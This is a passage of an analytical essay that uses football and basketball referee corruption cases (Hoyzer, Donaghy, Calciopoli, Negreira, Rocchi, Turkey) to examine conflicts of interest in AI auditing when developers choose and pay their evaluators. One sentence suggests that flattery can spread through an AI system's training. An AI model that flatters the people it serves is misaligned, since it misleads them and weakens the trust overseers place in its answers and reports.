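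Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should have expertise, hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the last condition would exclude a small firm that earned most of its income from Anthropic, and any evaluator embedded in a developer's offices, because it relies on that developer's computers and staff. Desai would instead have assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their work. Her version is easier to satisfy, but the auditor who stood to lose 3 million would still have a conflict of interest after disclosing it.

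A stronger remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor, which researchers have tested in an experiment with auditors of industrial pollution. Whoever chose the auditors would have a role similar to that of football's referee designator, and developers would then have an interest in who held that post.

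## Bribed referees

Nobody has shown that an AI developer bought a tester's verdict outright. Bribery is better documented in sport, because prosecutors traced the payments and courts recorded the amounts. Robert Hoyzer, a German football referee, took payments from a gambler in 2004. Tim Donaghy, a referee in the National Basketball Association (NBA), sold predictions to gamblers during the 2006–07 season, including some about games he was refereeing.

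### First contact

DW reports that Hoyzer spent much of his free time in a Berlin café run by three brothers named Sapina, and that he later said the expensive cars outside had impressed him. Ante Sapina, the gambler among the brothers, got to know him gradually from early 2004. By May they had a plan, according to Football Economy (2005), and its first match was a regional league game between Paderborn and Chemnitz on 22 May.

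Sapina's reasons appear in a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2006). He had won so much by betting honestly that Berlin's bookmakers limited his stakes. By 2003 only Oddset, run by the state lottery, would take large bets from him, and he considered its odds the worst in Europe. He had lost between €300,000 and €500,000 there by the spring of 2004, and he decided to recover the money by bribing players and referees.

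Donaghy was already betting when the gamblers approached him. According to *Memorandum and Order* (Amon, 2008), the federal judge's ruling on compensation for the NBA, Donaghy started during the 2003–04 season. He passed his predictions, or "picks", to a friend, Jack Concannon, who placed the bets for both of them. In December 2006 James Battista, a professional gambler, and Thomas Martino told Donaghy they knew about this, and Battista offered to pay him for picks instead.

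They could have exposed him, so their approach carried at least a possible threat. But prosecutors wrote that Donaghy had never claimed to be an unwilling participant. In *My comments on the ESPN the Magazine piece about Tim Donaghy*, Griffin, a former police officer who wrote a book about the case, objects to the word "bribe". He argues that a bribe pays someone to change his behaviour, and Donaghy was already betting on his own games. Griffin has a point about the legal definition, but the fee still gave Donaghy a reason to want one team to do well.

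A bribed referee can also recruit others. Hoyzer helped Sapina recruit a colleague, Dominik Marks, and the BGH considered this no less serious than fixing a match.

### The price

Both referees were cheap to bribe. Hoyzer received €67,000 and a television for fixing or trying to fix nine matches, or about €7,400 a match. Sapina made more than €750,000 on just one of them, according to the indictment cited by DW. His payments and promises to referees and players ranged from €3,000 to €50,000, and the largest was for a match on which he lost his bets.

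Donaghy got $2,000 for each correct pick and owed nothing for a wrong one, as Harvard Law School's *2007 NBA Ref Scandal Back in Play* (2019) explains. The NBA paid him more than that, about $4,200 a game. His compensation for 68 games in the 2006–07 regular season was $286,211.67, including travel.

In the bribery model, an official asks for enough to cover the risk of losing his career. Three more seasons at Donaghy's rate would have brought him about $860,000. Even ignoring prison, a $2,000 fee covers the risk of losing that income only if the chance of getting caught over any one game is below about one in 430. After three years of betting without punishment, he may have thought the risk was that small, or he may not have calculated it at all. Since Battista and Martino already knew his secret, refusing their money would not have made him safe from exposure.

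Paying only for correct picks saved the buyers money and gave the referee a reason to keep the picks from failing.

### Decisions that a referee can bend

Goals are scarce in football, so a referee can settle a match with one penalty, but everyone in the stadium will see and judge the decision. On 21 August 2004 Hoyzer refereed a German Cup match between Paderborn, a regional league side, and Hamburg, from the top division. Hamburg led by two goals, but Hoyzer sent off their striker Emile Mpenza and gave Paderborn two penalties, and Paderborn won 4–2.

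Hoyzer had help from a player. He told the court that he went up to Paderborn's captain, Thijs Waterink, and said, "Come on, Wate, do something." Shortly afterwards Waterink collapsed in the penalty area and Hoyzer gave the penalty, according to The Independent's *German referee jailed for two years*. Mail & Guardian's *Bundesliga scandal snowballs* (2005) reports that Waterink had received €10,000 from an anonymous backer as an incentive to beat Hamburg. Waterink's fall gave Hoyzer a way to justify the penalty if anyone questioned it.

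Basketball referees make many smaller decisions. Gamblers also usually bet against a *point spread*, a head start that the bookmaker gives the weaker team. If the spread is eight points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than eight. A referee can therefore decide a bet without changing who wins the game, and few people in the arena will feel cheated.

Suppose each team makes ten borderline contacts, any of which a referee could reasonably call a foul or ignore. A referee who calls six against one team and four against the other has made no provable mistake. If each of the two extra fouls leads to two free throws, and players make 75% of them, the extra fouls are worth three points on average. That is often enough to change which bets win when the margin is close to the point spread.

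### Why so many fixes failed

Even so, bribed referees were unreliable. Only four of the ten frauds in the German case paid out, each bringing Sapina between €300,000 and €870,000. The BGH noted that many of the attempts failed despite considerable interference in the match. Rediff reports that one of Hoyzer's matches ended with the desired result without any intervention from him.

Part of the trouble was that Oddset made Sapina place combination bets, in which he had to predict several matches correctly, and he had bribed people in only some of them. Suppose a ticket covers three matches. In the first, Sapina bets on an underdog with a 20% chance of winning, and his predictions for the other two are each 50% likely to be right, so the ticket has a 5% chance of winning. If a bribed referee raises the underdog's chance to 60%, the ticket's chance rises to 15%. It will still probably lose,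 but it is worth three times what Sapina paid for it.

The BGH used similar reasoning to decide when the fraud took place. Anyone who places a bet implicitly declares that he has not rigged the event, so Sapina deceived the bookmaker when he handed in the ticket. The bookmaker suffered a loss at that moment, because it had sold a chance of winning too cheaply. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a penalty had changed the result, or even that the referee had kept his promise.

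### Concealment

Hiding the payments was fairly easy. Concannon told the betting service that he was betting alone. Later, Martino took Donaghy's picks by telephone, relayed them to Battista, and delivered cash at meetings in Pennsylvania and Toronto.

Hiding the bets was harder, because a fix is worth paying for only if somebody stakes a lot of money on an unlikely result. Sapina's brothers helped him, and Milan Sapina placed bets on one match in Italy. But Oddset says it noticed something wrong with the Paderborn match almost at once and faxed the German football federation within 48 hours. The federation's president denied this. If Oddset is right, the federation had a warning about Hoyzer five months before the scandal became public.

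### Discovery and punishment

Hoyzer's fellow referees reported their suspicions to the authorities, and police arrested him in February 2005. He confessed, named other referees and testified against the gamblers.

The NBA had a chance to catch Donaghy in 2005. After his neighbours sued him, alleging harassment, the league also looked into an allegation that he gambled. He denied it, and private investigators who asked their sources about more than sixty casinos found no sign that any had given him credit or free perks. Donaghy was betting with a bookmaking service through a friend, which a search of casinos was unlikely to reveal. The FBI came across him while investigating organised crime and contacted the NBA on 20 June 2007, according to EBSCO's *NBA Referee Tim Donaghy Is Sentenced to Prison for Betting on Games*. He resigned in July and pleaded guilty in August.

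A Berlin court passed sentence in the German case in November 2005, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected all the appeals in December 2006. The American sentences followed in 2008.

| Person | Part in the scheme | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ante Sapina | Paid referees and players, placed bets | 2 years 11 months |
| Robert Hoyzer | Referee | 2 years 5 months |
| Dominik Marks | Referee | 18 months, suspended |
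| Milan Sapina | Helped his brother and placed bets | 16 months, suspended |
| Filip Sapina | Encouraged Hoyzer | 12 months, suspended |
| Tim Donaghy | Referee | 15 months |
| James Battista | Bought picks, placed bets | 15 months |
| Thomas Martino | Carried picks and cash | 1 year |

Hoyzer's sentence surprised many people because prosecutors had asked for it to be suspended in return for his testimony. The presiding judge, quoted in TNT Sports' *Match-fixing ref jailed*, called his conduct "a serious crime" and said that he had also tried to recruit other officials. A heavy sentence does more to deter corruption, but it also gives the next referee less reason to confess and name the others.

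The federation also banned Hoyzer for life and agreed to pay Hamburg at least €2 million in compensation for its exit from the cup, as The Irish Times' *German referee is banned for life for match-fixing* reports. The payment could not undo all the harm, because Hamburg had dismissed its coach after the defeat. In the American case, Judge Amon ordered the three men to pay the NBA $217,266.94. Most of this covered the league's legal costs, and $67,343.92 was Donaghy's pay for the 16 games he refereed after giving Battista and Martino a pick.

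### Whether Donaghy altered his calls

Donaghy admits selling picks on games he refereed but denies making calls to help them win. He says he relied on confidential information, such as which officials would work a game, how they got on with particular players, and who was injured. At least one game fits his account well. On 26 December 2006 he had picked Memphis to beat Washington in a game he was about to referee. Then an official scorer came into the locker room and said Memphis were "all banged up". Donaghy phoned Martino to change his pick, and Washington won by 15 points.

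Prosecutors reported no evidence that he had intentionally made a call to help a pick. But they made him accept in his plea agreement that his financial interest had compromised his objectivity. A later court filing said the interest might have affected him subconsciously.

The NBA hired a former prosecutor, Lawrence Pedowitz, to investigate. His report, quoted at length by Whitaker (2008) in *Links*, covers 17 games in which Donaghy had a financial interest. Pedowitz's team and the league's experts watched them on video. Donaghy made almost no errors in some games and many in others, but the errors didn't seem to favour one team. Pedowitz concluded that he could not contradict the government. He found it plausible that Donaghy had not manipulated games, partly because the two other referees on the court might have challenged a deliberately wrong call. But Donaghy refused to speak to him,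 and the government would not share its private evidence.

Eden (2019), investigating for the broadcaster ESPN, concluded that Donaghy had deliberately altered calls. ESPN studied 40 games from December 2006 to March 2007 and set aside ten that were too one-sided. In 23 of the other 30, his foul calls favoured the team that had attracted heavier betting, while in three they went against it and in four they were neutral, according to Bleacher Report. ESPN put the odds against an unbiased referee producing this pattern at 6,155 to 1.

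Any such figure depends heavily on how honest referees would have called the same games. If each of the 26 games that leaned one way had been equally likely to favour either team, the chance of at least 23 favouring the more heavily backed team would be about one in 23,000. But those teams may also have tended to be better, or at home, and so have received more favourable calls from any referee. If an honest referee would favour them 60% of the time, the chance rises to about one in 630, which is still small. Neither figure is the probability that Donaghy was innocent, which also depends on the rest of the evidence.

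NBC Sports' *NBA emphasizes its investigation never concluded Tim Donaghy didn’t fix games* prints the league's objections in full. The league said that ESPN had refused to share its data and that the NBA could not reproduce the result. ESPN seemed to have counted only fouls, treated them all alike, and left out about 50 calls that it could not attribute to a particular referee. Seattle had committed one of the suspicious fouls on purpose, with 23 seconds left in a game against Dallas. The NBA also denied that Pedowitz had ever cleared Donaghy, saying he had only found no reason to disagree with the government.

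The number of games is another difficulty. According to the court, Donaghy gave Battista and Martino picks on 16 games that he refereed that season, yet ESPN found its pattern across 30. Either many of those 30 games had no pick attached and the pattern needs another explanation, or the official count is too low. An undercount is quite possible. Griffin points out in *On the FBI and the NBA “concluding” Tim Donaghy didn’t fix games* that Donaghy claimed not to remember which games he had bet on or which side he had taken. The FBI had no betting records to check him against, Battista refused to cooperate, and Martino had lied to the grand jury.

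Griffin also argues that the agents who watched the tapes were wrong to look for incorrect calls, because a careful referee would have used calls that were technically correct but unusual. The same criticism applies at least partly to Pedowitz's review, because a referee who penalises borderline contact more strictly at one end of the court may make no error that an expert could identify.

Donaghy's calls probably favoured his picks, though nobody has proved it. He had the opportunity, his pay depended on the results, and the video evidence can't rule out the most likely method. It is harder to say whether he did it consciously. Phil Scala, the FBI supervisor on the case, told him that a referee who bets on a game cannot make unbiased decisions in the grey areas, whatever he intends. If Scala is right, money could distort a verdict even if the referee believed he was being fair.

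### A bet with no briber

From 2003 until late 2006, Donaghy bet his own money on results, and nobody paid him for picks. A bet can give a referee the same financial interest in the result as a fee. A referee paid $2,000 for a correct pick is $2,000 better off if the team he picked covers the spread than if it doesn't. The same is true if he bets $1,000 at even odds, because he gains $1,000 if he is right and loses $1,000 if he is wrong.

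A referee's own bet is easier to hide than a bribe, because nobody has to approach him or hand him cash, and there may be no accomplice who could confess. Donaghy's arrangement with Concannon lasted three seasons, while the one with Battista and Martino lasted about four months. A referee who bets is also an obvious person for a gambler to approach, as Battista approached Donaghy.

In October 2025 the Turkish football federation announced that 371 of its 571 active referees had betting accounts and that 152 were actively betting. One had placed 18,227 bets, and 42 had each bet on more than 1,000 matches. bianet reports that the federation banned 150 of the 152 for between eight months and a year, and that two cases were still open at the end of October. Prosecutors were investigating separately, and arrests at the country's referee board followed in 2026.

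None of the 152 referees appeared to have bet on a match he officiated himself, according to Yücel (2025), in *Betting scandal involving referees rocks Turkish football*, so these figures don't mean that they were all fixing matches. Having an account also doesn't prove that a referee used it, and one well-known referee, Zorbay Küçük, said that somebody else had opened an account in his name. But a referee who bets on a colleague's match has a reason to speak to that colleague. Under Turkish law, such contact could turn a betting offence into match-fixing, with a prison sentence of up to four and a half years. The suspects included seven referees and 15 assistant referees from the top division.

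The NBA's rules banned almost all gambling, but Pedowitz found that 52 of the 57 referees he interviewed had done some. Most of it was harmless, like buying lottery tickets or betting on a round of golf, and the commissioner disciplined none of them. A rule that nearly everyone breaks in small ways doesn't help much in finding the one person who is breaking it seriously.

### Clubs that pay for results

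A gambler profits when a result differs from what the odds imply, and he may not care which team wins. A club wants to win its own matches and can bribe a referee without placing any bets, so a bookmaker may have nothing to notice.

In June 2026 the Czech football association expelled Karviná from the top division, a month or so after the club had won the national cup. The association's ethics committee found that Jan Wolf, mayor of the town that owns the club, had offered bribes to two referees and two players in 2024 over one league match and Karviná's two relegation play-off games. Koena (2026), in *Czech Cup winner Karvina relegated, fined for match-fixing*, reports that the committee fined the club 10 million koruna (about $480,000), fined Wolf 3 million and banned him from football for 12 years. As of 17 June the club still had time to appeal. The case was part of a much larger one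 in which police had detained dozens of people in nationwide raids and, by March, the association was investigating 47 individuals and teams.

On 13 July 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Valery Skorodumov, former general director of the football club Torpedo Moscow, to two years in a penal colony and barred him from managing professional sport for three years. He had pleaded guilty to seven counts of improperly influencing sporting results. Investigators alleged that he, the club's owner and an employee had influenced 20 matches in Russia's second tier in 2024–25, hoping to win promotion to the Premier League. These details come from *Экс-глава "Торпедо" Скородумов получил 2 года по делу о подкупе арбитров* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

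Under Torpedo's alleged price list, a referee would receive between 500,000 and 3 million roubles if the club won. In some cases he could earn another 250,000 to 500,000 for giving a penalty against the opponents or sending off one of their players. A referee paid only for a win bears the risk that Torpedo's strikers will miss. The extra payments rewarded decisions he controlled, so he gained from giving a penalty even if the match was already won.

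### Pay, discretion and checks

Whether a referee takes bribes may depend less on his pay than on the gap between his pay and what other people can make from his decisions. On one afternoon in Paderborn, that gap was several hundred thousand euros. Low pay is the usual explanation for corrupt referees, and it probably matters in the lower divisions. All seven of Hoyzer's matches that the German federation listed in early 2005 were in the lower leagues or the cup, and Torpedo was playing in a second division. But Donaghy earned more in one regular season than many people earn in five years.

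A briber also benefits when one official can decide the match. A football referee can give a penalty on his own authority, whereas Donaghy always had two colleagues on the court. Their presence made an outrageous call risky but gave much less protection against a slightly strict one, because referees expect to disagree about borderline contact and have no reason to stop the game over it.

This is why discretion is so useful to a corrupt referee. If a rule has a clear answer, anyone can check the decision against it. Where two honest referees might differ, a dishonest one can choose whichever decision earns the bribe, and each decision is defensible when reviewed on its own.

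Checks on referees were rare in some of these cases, but the NBA checked its referees often. By 2008 its observers were recording between 65,000 and 70,000 officiating events a season and marking calls as right or wrong. When the scandal broke, the league's commissioner, David Stern, said Donaghy was in the top tier for accuracy. The league had measured how often he was right, which doesn't show whether his decisions helped the side the gamblers had backed.

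That would have required someone to compare Donaghy's games with the betting on them. Griffin did so for his book, using public records of how the odds moved, which the FBI never looked at. He describes the betting patterns as absurd.

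## Control over who is appointed to judge

A club that influences which referee is appointed leaves no trace in the betting odds and may not have to pay the referee.

In most professional leagues, a small group of officials controls a referee's career. Observers grade each performance, and the grades help decide who moves up a division, joins the international list or drops out. The referee designator assigns referees to matches, and where referees earn a fee for each match, one who falls out of favour with the designator loses income at once.

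### How a career can replace a bribe

In the earlier model of bribery, a referee's future earnings made him expensive to corrupt because he would lose them if caught. But when the person who wants a favourable verdict can influence his career, those earnings make him easier to corrupt.

The official in the invented case wanted 120,000 when the chance of detection was 20%. Suppose refusing to help a powerful club would lower his chance of a promotion worth 400,000 by 30 percentage points. Refusing would then cost him 120,000 on average, so his asking price falls to zero. The chance of detection probably falls too, since there is no cash to trace.

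Nobody has to tell a referee to favour a club. If two colleagues award penalties against the same club and spend the next month in a lower division, he may conclude that such penalties are bad for a career, even if they were moved for an innocent reason. Over several seasons, referees who never upset strong clubs could also be promoted more often. Flattery can spread through an AI system's training in a similar way.

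Controlling who referees its matches can help a club even if every referee is honest and doesn't know why he was chosen. For example, five referees might differ slightly in how much physical play they allow, so that the club's chance of winning is 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% or 54%, depending on who takes the match. Always getting the most favourable referee instead of a random one would raise its average chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Over a 38-match season, that is about one and a half extra wins, enough to decide a close title race.

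A designator is also a more convenient target than a referee, because a club that wants help all season would otherwise have to approach many referees, any of whom might report it. An AI developer that picks its own auditor already has the designator's power, so it doesn't need to win one over.

### Calciopoli

The best-known case of influence over appointments is Calciopoli, the Italian football scandal of 2006. It centred on Luciano Moggi, general manager of Juventus; Antonio Giraudo, the club's chief executive; and Pierluigi Pairetto and Paolo Bergamo, the two officials who assigned referees to matches.

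According to Silei's *Per una storia della ‘lunga’ Calciopoli*, prosecutors in Turin tapped the phones of Moggi, Giraudo and Pairetto in August and September 2004. The recorded calls concerned pre-season friendlies, and the prosecutors decided this was not enough for a trial. They closed the case in July 2005 but sent the material to the Italian football federation, the European governing body UEFA and prosecutors in Rome.

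Prosecutors in Naples, who did not know about the Turin taps, had started their own in October 2004. They listened for the whole season and extended the taps to Bergamo, the referee Massimo De Santis, a vice-president of the federation and the president of the referees' association. In transcripts that newspapers printed in May 2006, the suspects discussed Maseratis, expensive watches and steered appointments. The Naples prosecutors also said that Moggi had given designators and referees foreign SIM cards, which would have made their calls harder to tap.

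Serie A, the top division, drew its referees by lot that season, but the designators chose the names for each draw. Someone who could influence that list could keep an unwelcome referee off it without rigging the draw.

The inquiry covered 19 matches and spread from Juventus to Milan, Fiorentina and Lazio. The federation's president and vice-president resigned, as did the head of the referees' association. Sports tribunals took away Juventus's 2004–05 title and moved the club from first place to last in 2005–06, which sent it down to Serie B. The federation gave the 2005–06 title to Inter. After appeals and arbitration, the four clubs received the following penalties.

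| Club | Penalty in 2005–06 | Penalty in 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Juventus | Moved to last place and relegated | 9 points, in Serie B |
| Fiorentina | 30 points | 15 points |
| Milan | 30 points | 8 points |
| Lazio | 30 points | 3 points |

The tribunals also banned Moggi and Giraudo from football for five years, and later for life.

The criminal courts took much longer. In November 2011 a court in Naples sentenced Moggi to five years and four months in prison, which an appeal court reduced to two years and four months in 2013. In March 2015 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, cleared him of some individual counts of sporting fraud and annulled the rest of his conviction because too much time had passed. In its written reasons it still described him as the creator of an illegal system for influencing matches. De Santis had waived the time limit, and his conviction stood. The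 court cleared two other referees outright.

The courts found that a system existed, but its organiser has no final conviction because the time limit expired. That isn't an acquittal, though Juventus supporters sometimes treat it as one. Some charges about particular matches failed, although the courts accepted that there had been a wider arrangement.

Silei objects to the label "Moggi system" because other clubs were also involved, which suggests to him an established practice that one man, however powerful, could hardly have created. That seems right, and it makes the case more worrying. Designators can see that a single club lobbying them is asking for something unusual, but when several clubs do it, lobbying can come to look like part of the job, and a club that doesn't lobby may get the referees nobody else wanted.

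### Measuring the effect of referees' careers

The phone taps gave economists a list of suspicious matches that did not depend on odd results. In *Match Rigging and the Career Concerns of Referees* (2011), Tito Boeri and Battista Severgnini used data from the judicial inquiry and the 2004–05 Serie A season to examine how a match's features and the referee's career prospects related to whether investigators had identified the match as rigged. They argue that referees' career concerns allowed clubs to influence them without bribes. In an earlier version, *The Italian Job* (2008), they applied the pattern from 2004–05 to seasons without an inquiry and found signs of rigging well before the scandal.

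The study has an advantage over ESPN's work on Donaghy because it could use the investigators' list of matches, while ESPN had to infer misconduct from his refereeing decisions. But the matches on the list are only suspected cases, and the list depends on whose phones the investigators tapped. A rising referee also gets more of the important matches, which club officials are more likely to discuss on the phone, so he could appear in the inquiry more often even if ambition had no effect on his decisions.

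The number of suspicious matches is small too. A league of 20 clubs plays 380 matches in a season, so 19 is 5% of them. This makes it risky to search for rigged matches in other years. Suppose a statistical pattern picks out 80% of rigged matches and wrongly picks out 10% of clean ones. In a season with 19 rigged matches, it would flag about 15 of them, along with 36 clean ones. The pattern might show that a season looks suspicious overall, but using it to accuse a referee would be unfair.

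### Barcelona and the vice-president of the referees' committee

A Spanish judge is considering whether FC Barcelona paid for influence inside the body that runs refereeing. Between 2001 and 2018, the club paid José María Enríquez Negreira, a former referee who was then vice-president of the Spanish referees' technical committee. *Ex-Barça presidents deny bribing referees in their testimony in Negreira case* (Escudé Macià, 2025) puts the total at €7.5 million, or more than €400,000 a year. Other reports give figures from €7.3 million to €8.4 million, partly because some money went to Negreira's son Javier Enríquez or to companies connected with him.

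Two former presidents of the club, Sandro Rosell and Josep Maria Bartomeu, testified in September 2025 and denied bribing anyone. They said that earlier presidents had started the payments and that the money was for reports on referees, which helped the team prepare. Rosell added that each of the son's reports cost €250, which he said was too little to pay for bribes. Judicial sources told Escudé Macià that under Bartomeu the son was receiving €6,000 a month. The son said that he charged the market rate and had written reports for other clubs, including Villarreal.

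Witnesses gave different accounts of who used the reports. Gerard López, a former coach of Barcelona's reserve team, testified that his team used them and that they covered habits such as how often a referee showed cards. Luis Enrique and Ernesto Valverde, who coached the first team, had denied using them, according to Medio Tiempo's *Caso Negreira cierra fase de declaraciones* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since they concern different teams. But proof that the reports existed doesn't explain why Barcelona paid so much, because a club can buy a genuine report and still pay far more than it is worth to please the seller.

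Bartomeu's lawyer argued that there was no sporting corruption because nobody had said that Negreira paid a referee. This would be a good answer to a charge of passing on bribes, but it is weaker against the suspicion that Barcelona was buying goodwill in the committee, since a senior refereeing official might help a club through referees' grades and appointments without paying anyone. That possibility isn't evidence that Negreira did so, and the prosecution would still have to connect the money with an attempt to influence results.

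Rosell and Bartomeu also said that Barcelona was good enough to win without help. Barcelona did have excellent players, but so did Juventus, which won the 2004–05 title by seven points. A strong club may still want protection against an occasional bad game, and help is harder to notice when people already expect the club to win.

The case is still at the investigation stage. In September 2026 the judge, Alejandra Gil, refused to extend the investigation by six months (Pérez Medina, 2026, *La jueza del caso Negreira rechaza prorrogar seis meses más la instrucción*). Real Madrid had asked for the extension and prosecutors had supported it, on the grounds that the police had found solid evidence of continuing sporting corruption. The last witnesses testified on 13 November. Gil must now decide whether to open a trial, against whom and for which offences (El País, 2026, *La instrucción del ‘caso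 Negreira’ concluye las declaraciones*). The possible charges are corruption in sport and improper management of Barcelona's money.

Her decision was pending at last report. *Caso Negreira* (Montebueno, 2026) reports that she was waiting for financial documents from Barcelona on 14 November. Two weeks later, *Recta final del 'caso Negreira'* (Sierra, 2026) called a trial imminent, but that was the journalist's forecast. Negreira may never explain the payments in court. El País reported in May that a new forensic assessment had found him unfit to stand trial.

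### The investigation of Gianluca Rocchi

Twenty years after Calciopoli, prosecutors in Milan investigated another Italian designator, Gianluca Rocchi, who chose the referees for Serie A and Serie B. He stepped aside in April 2026 after learning that he was a suspect. According to LaPresse (2026), five people were under investigation, and a former linesman, Domenico Rocca, had reported the alleged interference.

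One accusation was that referees for four matches, three in 2025 and one in 2026, were chosen to suit Inter. Prosecutors suspected that Inter at first rejected the referee for its April 2026 match against Torino, and that Rocchi appointed him only after the club approved. They also suspected that Rocchi chose another referee for a match in May 2025 to avoid one whom Inter disliked. These details come from the news agency 9colonne, which summarised a Corriere della Sera report before the case collapsed.

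The other accusation concerned the video assistant referees, or VAR, who watch replays in a separate room and can advise the referee to look again. During Udinese against Parma on 1 March 2025, Rocchi allegedly banged on the window of their booth and recommended a review of a penalty decision, according to AP's *Italian soccer rocked by another refereeing scandal*. The officials in the booth depended on Rocchi for their next match, so his advice would have been hard to ignore, though a review may have been the right choice. The football federation had looked into a complaint about this incident in 2025 and dismissed it.

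In July 2026 the Milan prosecutors asked a judge to close the case about appointments. They said they had established individual episodes of alleged interference, but had found no "structured system aimed at interfering with appointments". Il Foglio's *The Milan Public Prosecutor’s Office has requested that the investigation into Inter* (2026) explains that the crime of sports fraud requires fraudulent conduct capable of altering the integrity of a single match. The prosecutors did not think they could prove such conduct in court.

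Milan prosecutors put Inter under investigation and dropped the case against it almost at once. According to Il Post's *La procura di Milano ha chiesto di archiviare l'indagine sul designatore* (2026), the club's liability depended on the sports fraud charge, so the case against the club ended with that charge. The decree on Inter was much harsher about the evidence than the public statement. L'Unione Sarda's *Referee case, the Prosecutor's Office* reports that the decree described the accusation against Rocchi as "mere inference" and said there was not enough material even to draft complete charges.

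The prosecutors may not all have agreed. Maurizio Ascione had worked on the case since October 2024 and was about to leave for another post. Adnkronos' *Inchiesta arbitri, la procura di Milano si 'spacca' su Rocchi e Inter* (2026) reported that he might not sign the request because he did not fully share his colleagues' assessment. His reported doubts make the file more interesting, but they don't change the outcome.

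The part about the VAR room went to prosecutors in Monza and was dismissed on 18 September, which ended the criminal case entirely, according to FiorentinaNews' *Archiviato il procedimento contro Rocchi e colleghi* (2026). Calcio News 24's *Inchiesta arbitri, la Procura FIGC archivia il caso Rocchi* (2026) reports that the federation's prosecutor also closed the sports case against Rocchi on 1 October, for lack of proof of direct contacts with clubs.

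The two sets of prosecutors could both be right. There may have been interference in some appointments without any provable contact between Rocchi and a club. A designator might also guess which referees a club dislikes and not appoint them, to avoid complaints. The club would then get some of the benefit of a corrupt arrangement without any agreement for a prosecutor to find.

### Detentions at the Turkish referee board

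In Turkey, the allegations concern the whole career system for referees. On 29 September 2026, police detained Ferhat Gündoğdu, chairman of the Turkish football federation's central referee board, and six other officials. Prosecutors allege that the suspects used false documents and systematic intimidation to improperly influence referees' classification, promotion exams and match appointments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish referee board chairman, officials detained in fraud probe*. The justice minister's account, reported in Xinhua's *Türkiye detains top football refereeing officials in corruption probe* (2026), also includes interference with scoring procedures.

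The evidence reportedly includes witness statements, phone records, expert reports and financial data. There is no reported verdict yet, and the allegations are unproven. The published accusations don't identify a club that benefited. If they are true, the officials may have been rewarding friends and punishing critics without trying to influence any particular match.

That could still affect matches. A referee promoted through a favour owes one to the person who arranged it, who can ask for it later. A referee who was failed unfairly in an exam would need somewhere safe to complain. But the president of the Active Referees Association was among those detained, and in the Italian case the Naples prosecutors tapped several people's phones, including that of the head of the referees' association.

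### Why a single match proves so little

In April 1998 Juventus played Inter with one point between them at the top of Serie A. The referee let play continue after a Juventus defender collided with Inter's striker Ronaldo in the penalty area, and moments later he gave a penalty to Juventus at the other end. Juventus won 1–0. Silei recalls that critics accused referees of "psychological subjection" to big clubs. The footage can't show whether the referee judged both incidents as he saw them, was in awe of a strong club, or was worried about his next appointment.

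Influence is harder to detect when it lies in the choice of referee. In the example of the five honest referees, every decision would survive a review, because each referee would have given it anyway. The only effect is that the club's chance of winning rises by four percentage points. An investigator using results alone would need about 625 matches to distinguish that rise from luck, if the threshold is two standard errors and the standard error of a proportion near one half is √(0.25/n). That is more than 16 seasons of league football, during which the club would have changed its players and coach several times.

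The way the law defines an offence can make it easier or harder to prosecute a club for influencing which referees are appointed. In the Hoyzer case, prosecutors did not have to show that a decision had changed the result. But an offence defined by its capacity to alter a single match fits poorly with a club that wants friendlier referees in general, because the club, unlike a gambler who bribes a referee, may not have a particular match in mind.

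Appointment records can reveal more than the matches do, but they need careful reading. If 20 referees are equally likely to take each of a club's 38 matches, a particular referee has about a 14% chance of getting none of them, so his absence for a season after a row with the club is weak evidence. If three referees had rows with the club and none of them returned all season, the chance of that under the same assumptions is about 0.2%, which would need an explanation.

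Designators may have good reason to keep a referee away from a club after a bitter match, to protect him and avoid another argument. But the appointments would look the same if the club had demanded his removal, and his colleagues would draw the same lesson. To tell which happened, an investigator has to learn why the designator made the choice, which is why the Italian cases depended so heavily on phone taps and people inside refereeing.

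## Threats against referees and against reporters whose accounts settle bets

Even a referee whom nobody has bribed or hand-picked has to work in front of a crowd, most of which usually wants the home team to win. He hears within a second what the spectators think of each decision. Nobody organises this pressure, and the spectators offer him nothing, and very few of them would ever threaten him.

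### What a crowd does to a referee

The best-known evidence concerns the time football referees add at the end of a match to make up for stoppages. In *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (2005), Luis Garicano, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Canice Prendergast examined 750 matches from two seasons of Spain's top division, 1994–95 and 1998–99. Referees added about three minutes on average. They added about four minutes (roughly 35% more) when the home team trailed by one goal, but only about two (29% less) when the visitors were the ones who needed a goal to draw level.

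The pattern disappeared when the match wasn't close, and it grew stronger after Spain raised the reward for a win from two points to three. The effect on results is smaller than it sounds, because a home team that scores 1.5 goals a match has about a 3% chance of scoring in any two minutes, or perhaps a little more if it is attacking desperately. Referees in the major European leagues have also tended to add time when either side is behind, which suggests some sympathy for the loser as well as deference to the crowd.

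The pandemic emptied stadiums in 2020, which let researchers compare the same leagues with and without spectators. *How does spectator presence affect football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,006 matches without spectators with almost 37,000 matches with them. The table gives the paper's estimates for the 2019–20 season. Each figure is the home team's average per match minus the visitors'.

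| Home minus away | With spectators | Without spectators |
|---|---|---|
| Fouls | −0.48 | +0.26 |
| Yellow cards | −0.33 | +0.15 |
| Shots | +2.38 | +1.04 |
| Goals | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Points | +0.39 | +0.32 |

With a crowd present, referees penalised the visitors more often. In empty stadiums they gave slightly more fouls and cards against the home team.

A wider study, *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021), supports the finding on cards. It covered 6,481 matches in 17 countries, 1,498 of them behind closed doors, and adjusted for differences between teams and between referees. Without a crowd, the gap in yellow cards narrowed by about a third of a card per match. Ordinary variation in attendance made no significant difference, so the presence of a crowd seems to have mattered more than its size. This is in some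 tension with the Spanish study, which found that crowd size did affect added time.

Researchers also disagree about which team the referees had been treating unfairly. Bryson's team found that visitors received fewer cards in empty stadiums, which suggests that crowds had been getting visitors punished. *No Fans–No Pressure* reports that cards for fouls rose for home teams and didn't change for visitors, suggesting instead that crowds had been getting home players let off.

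### How much of the home advantage comes from referees

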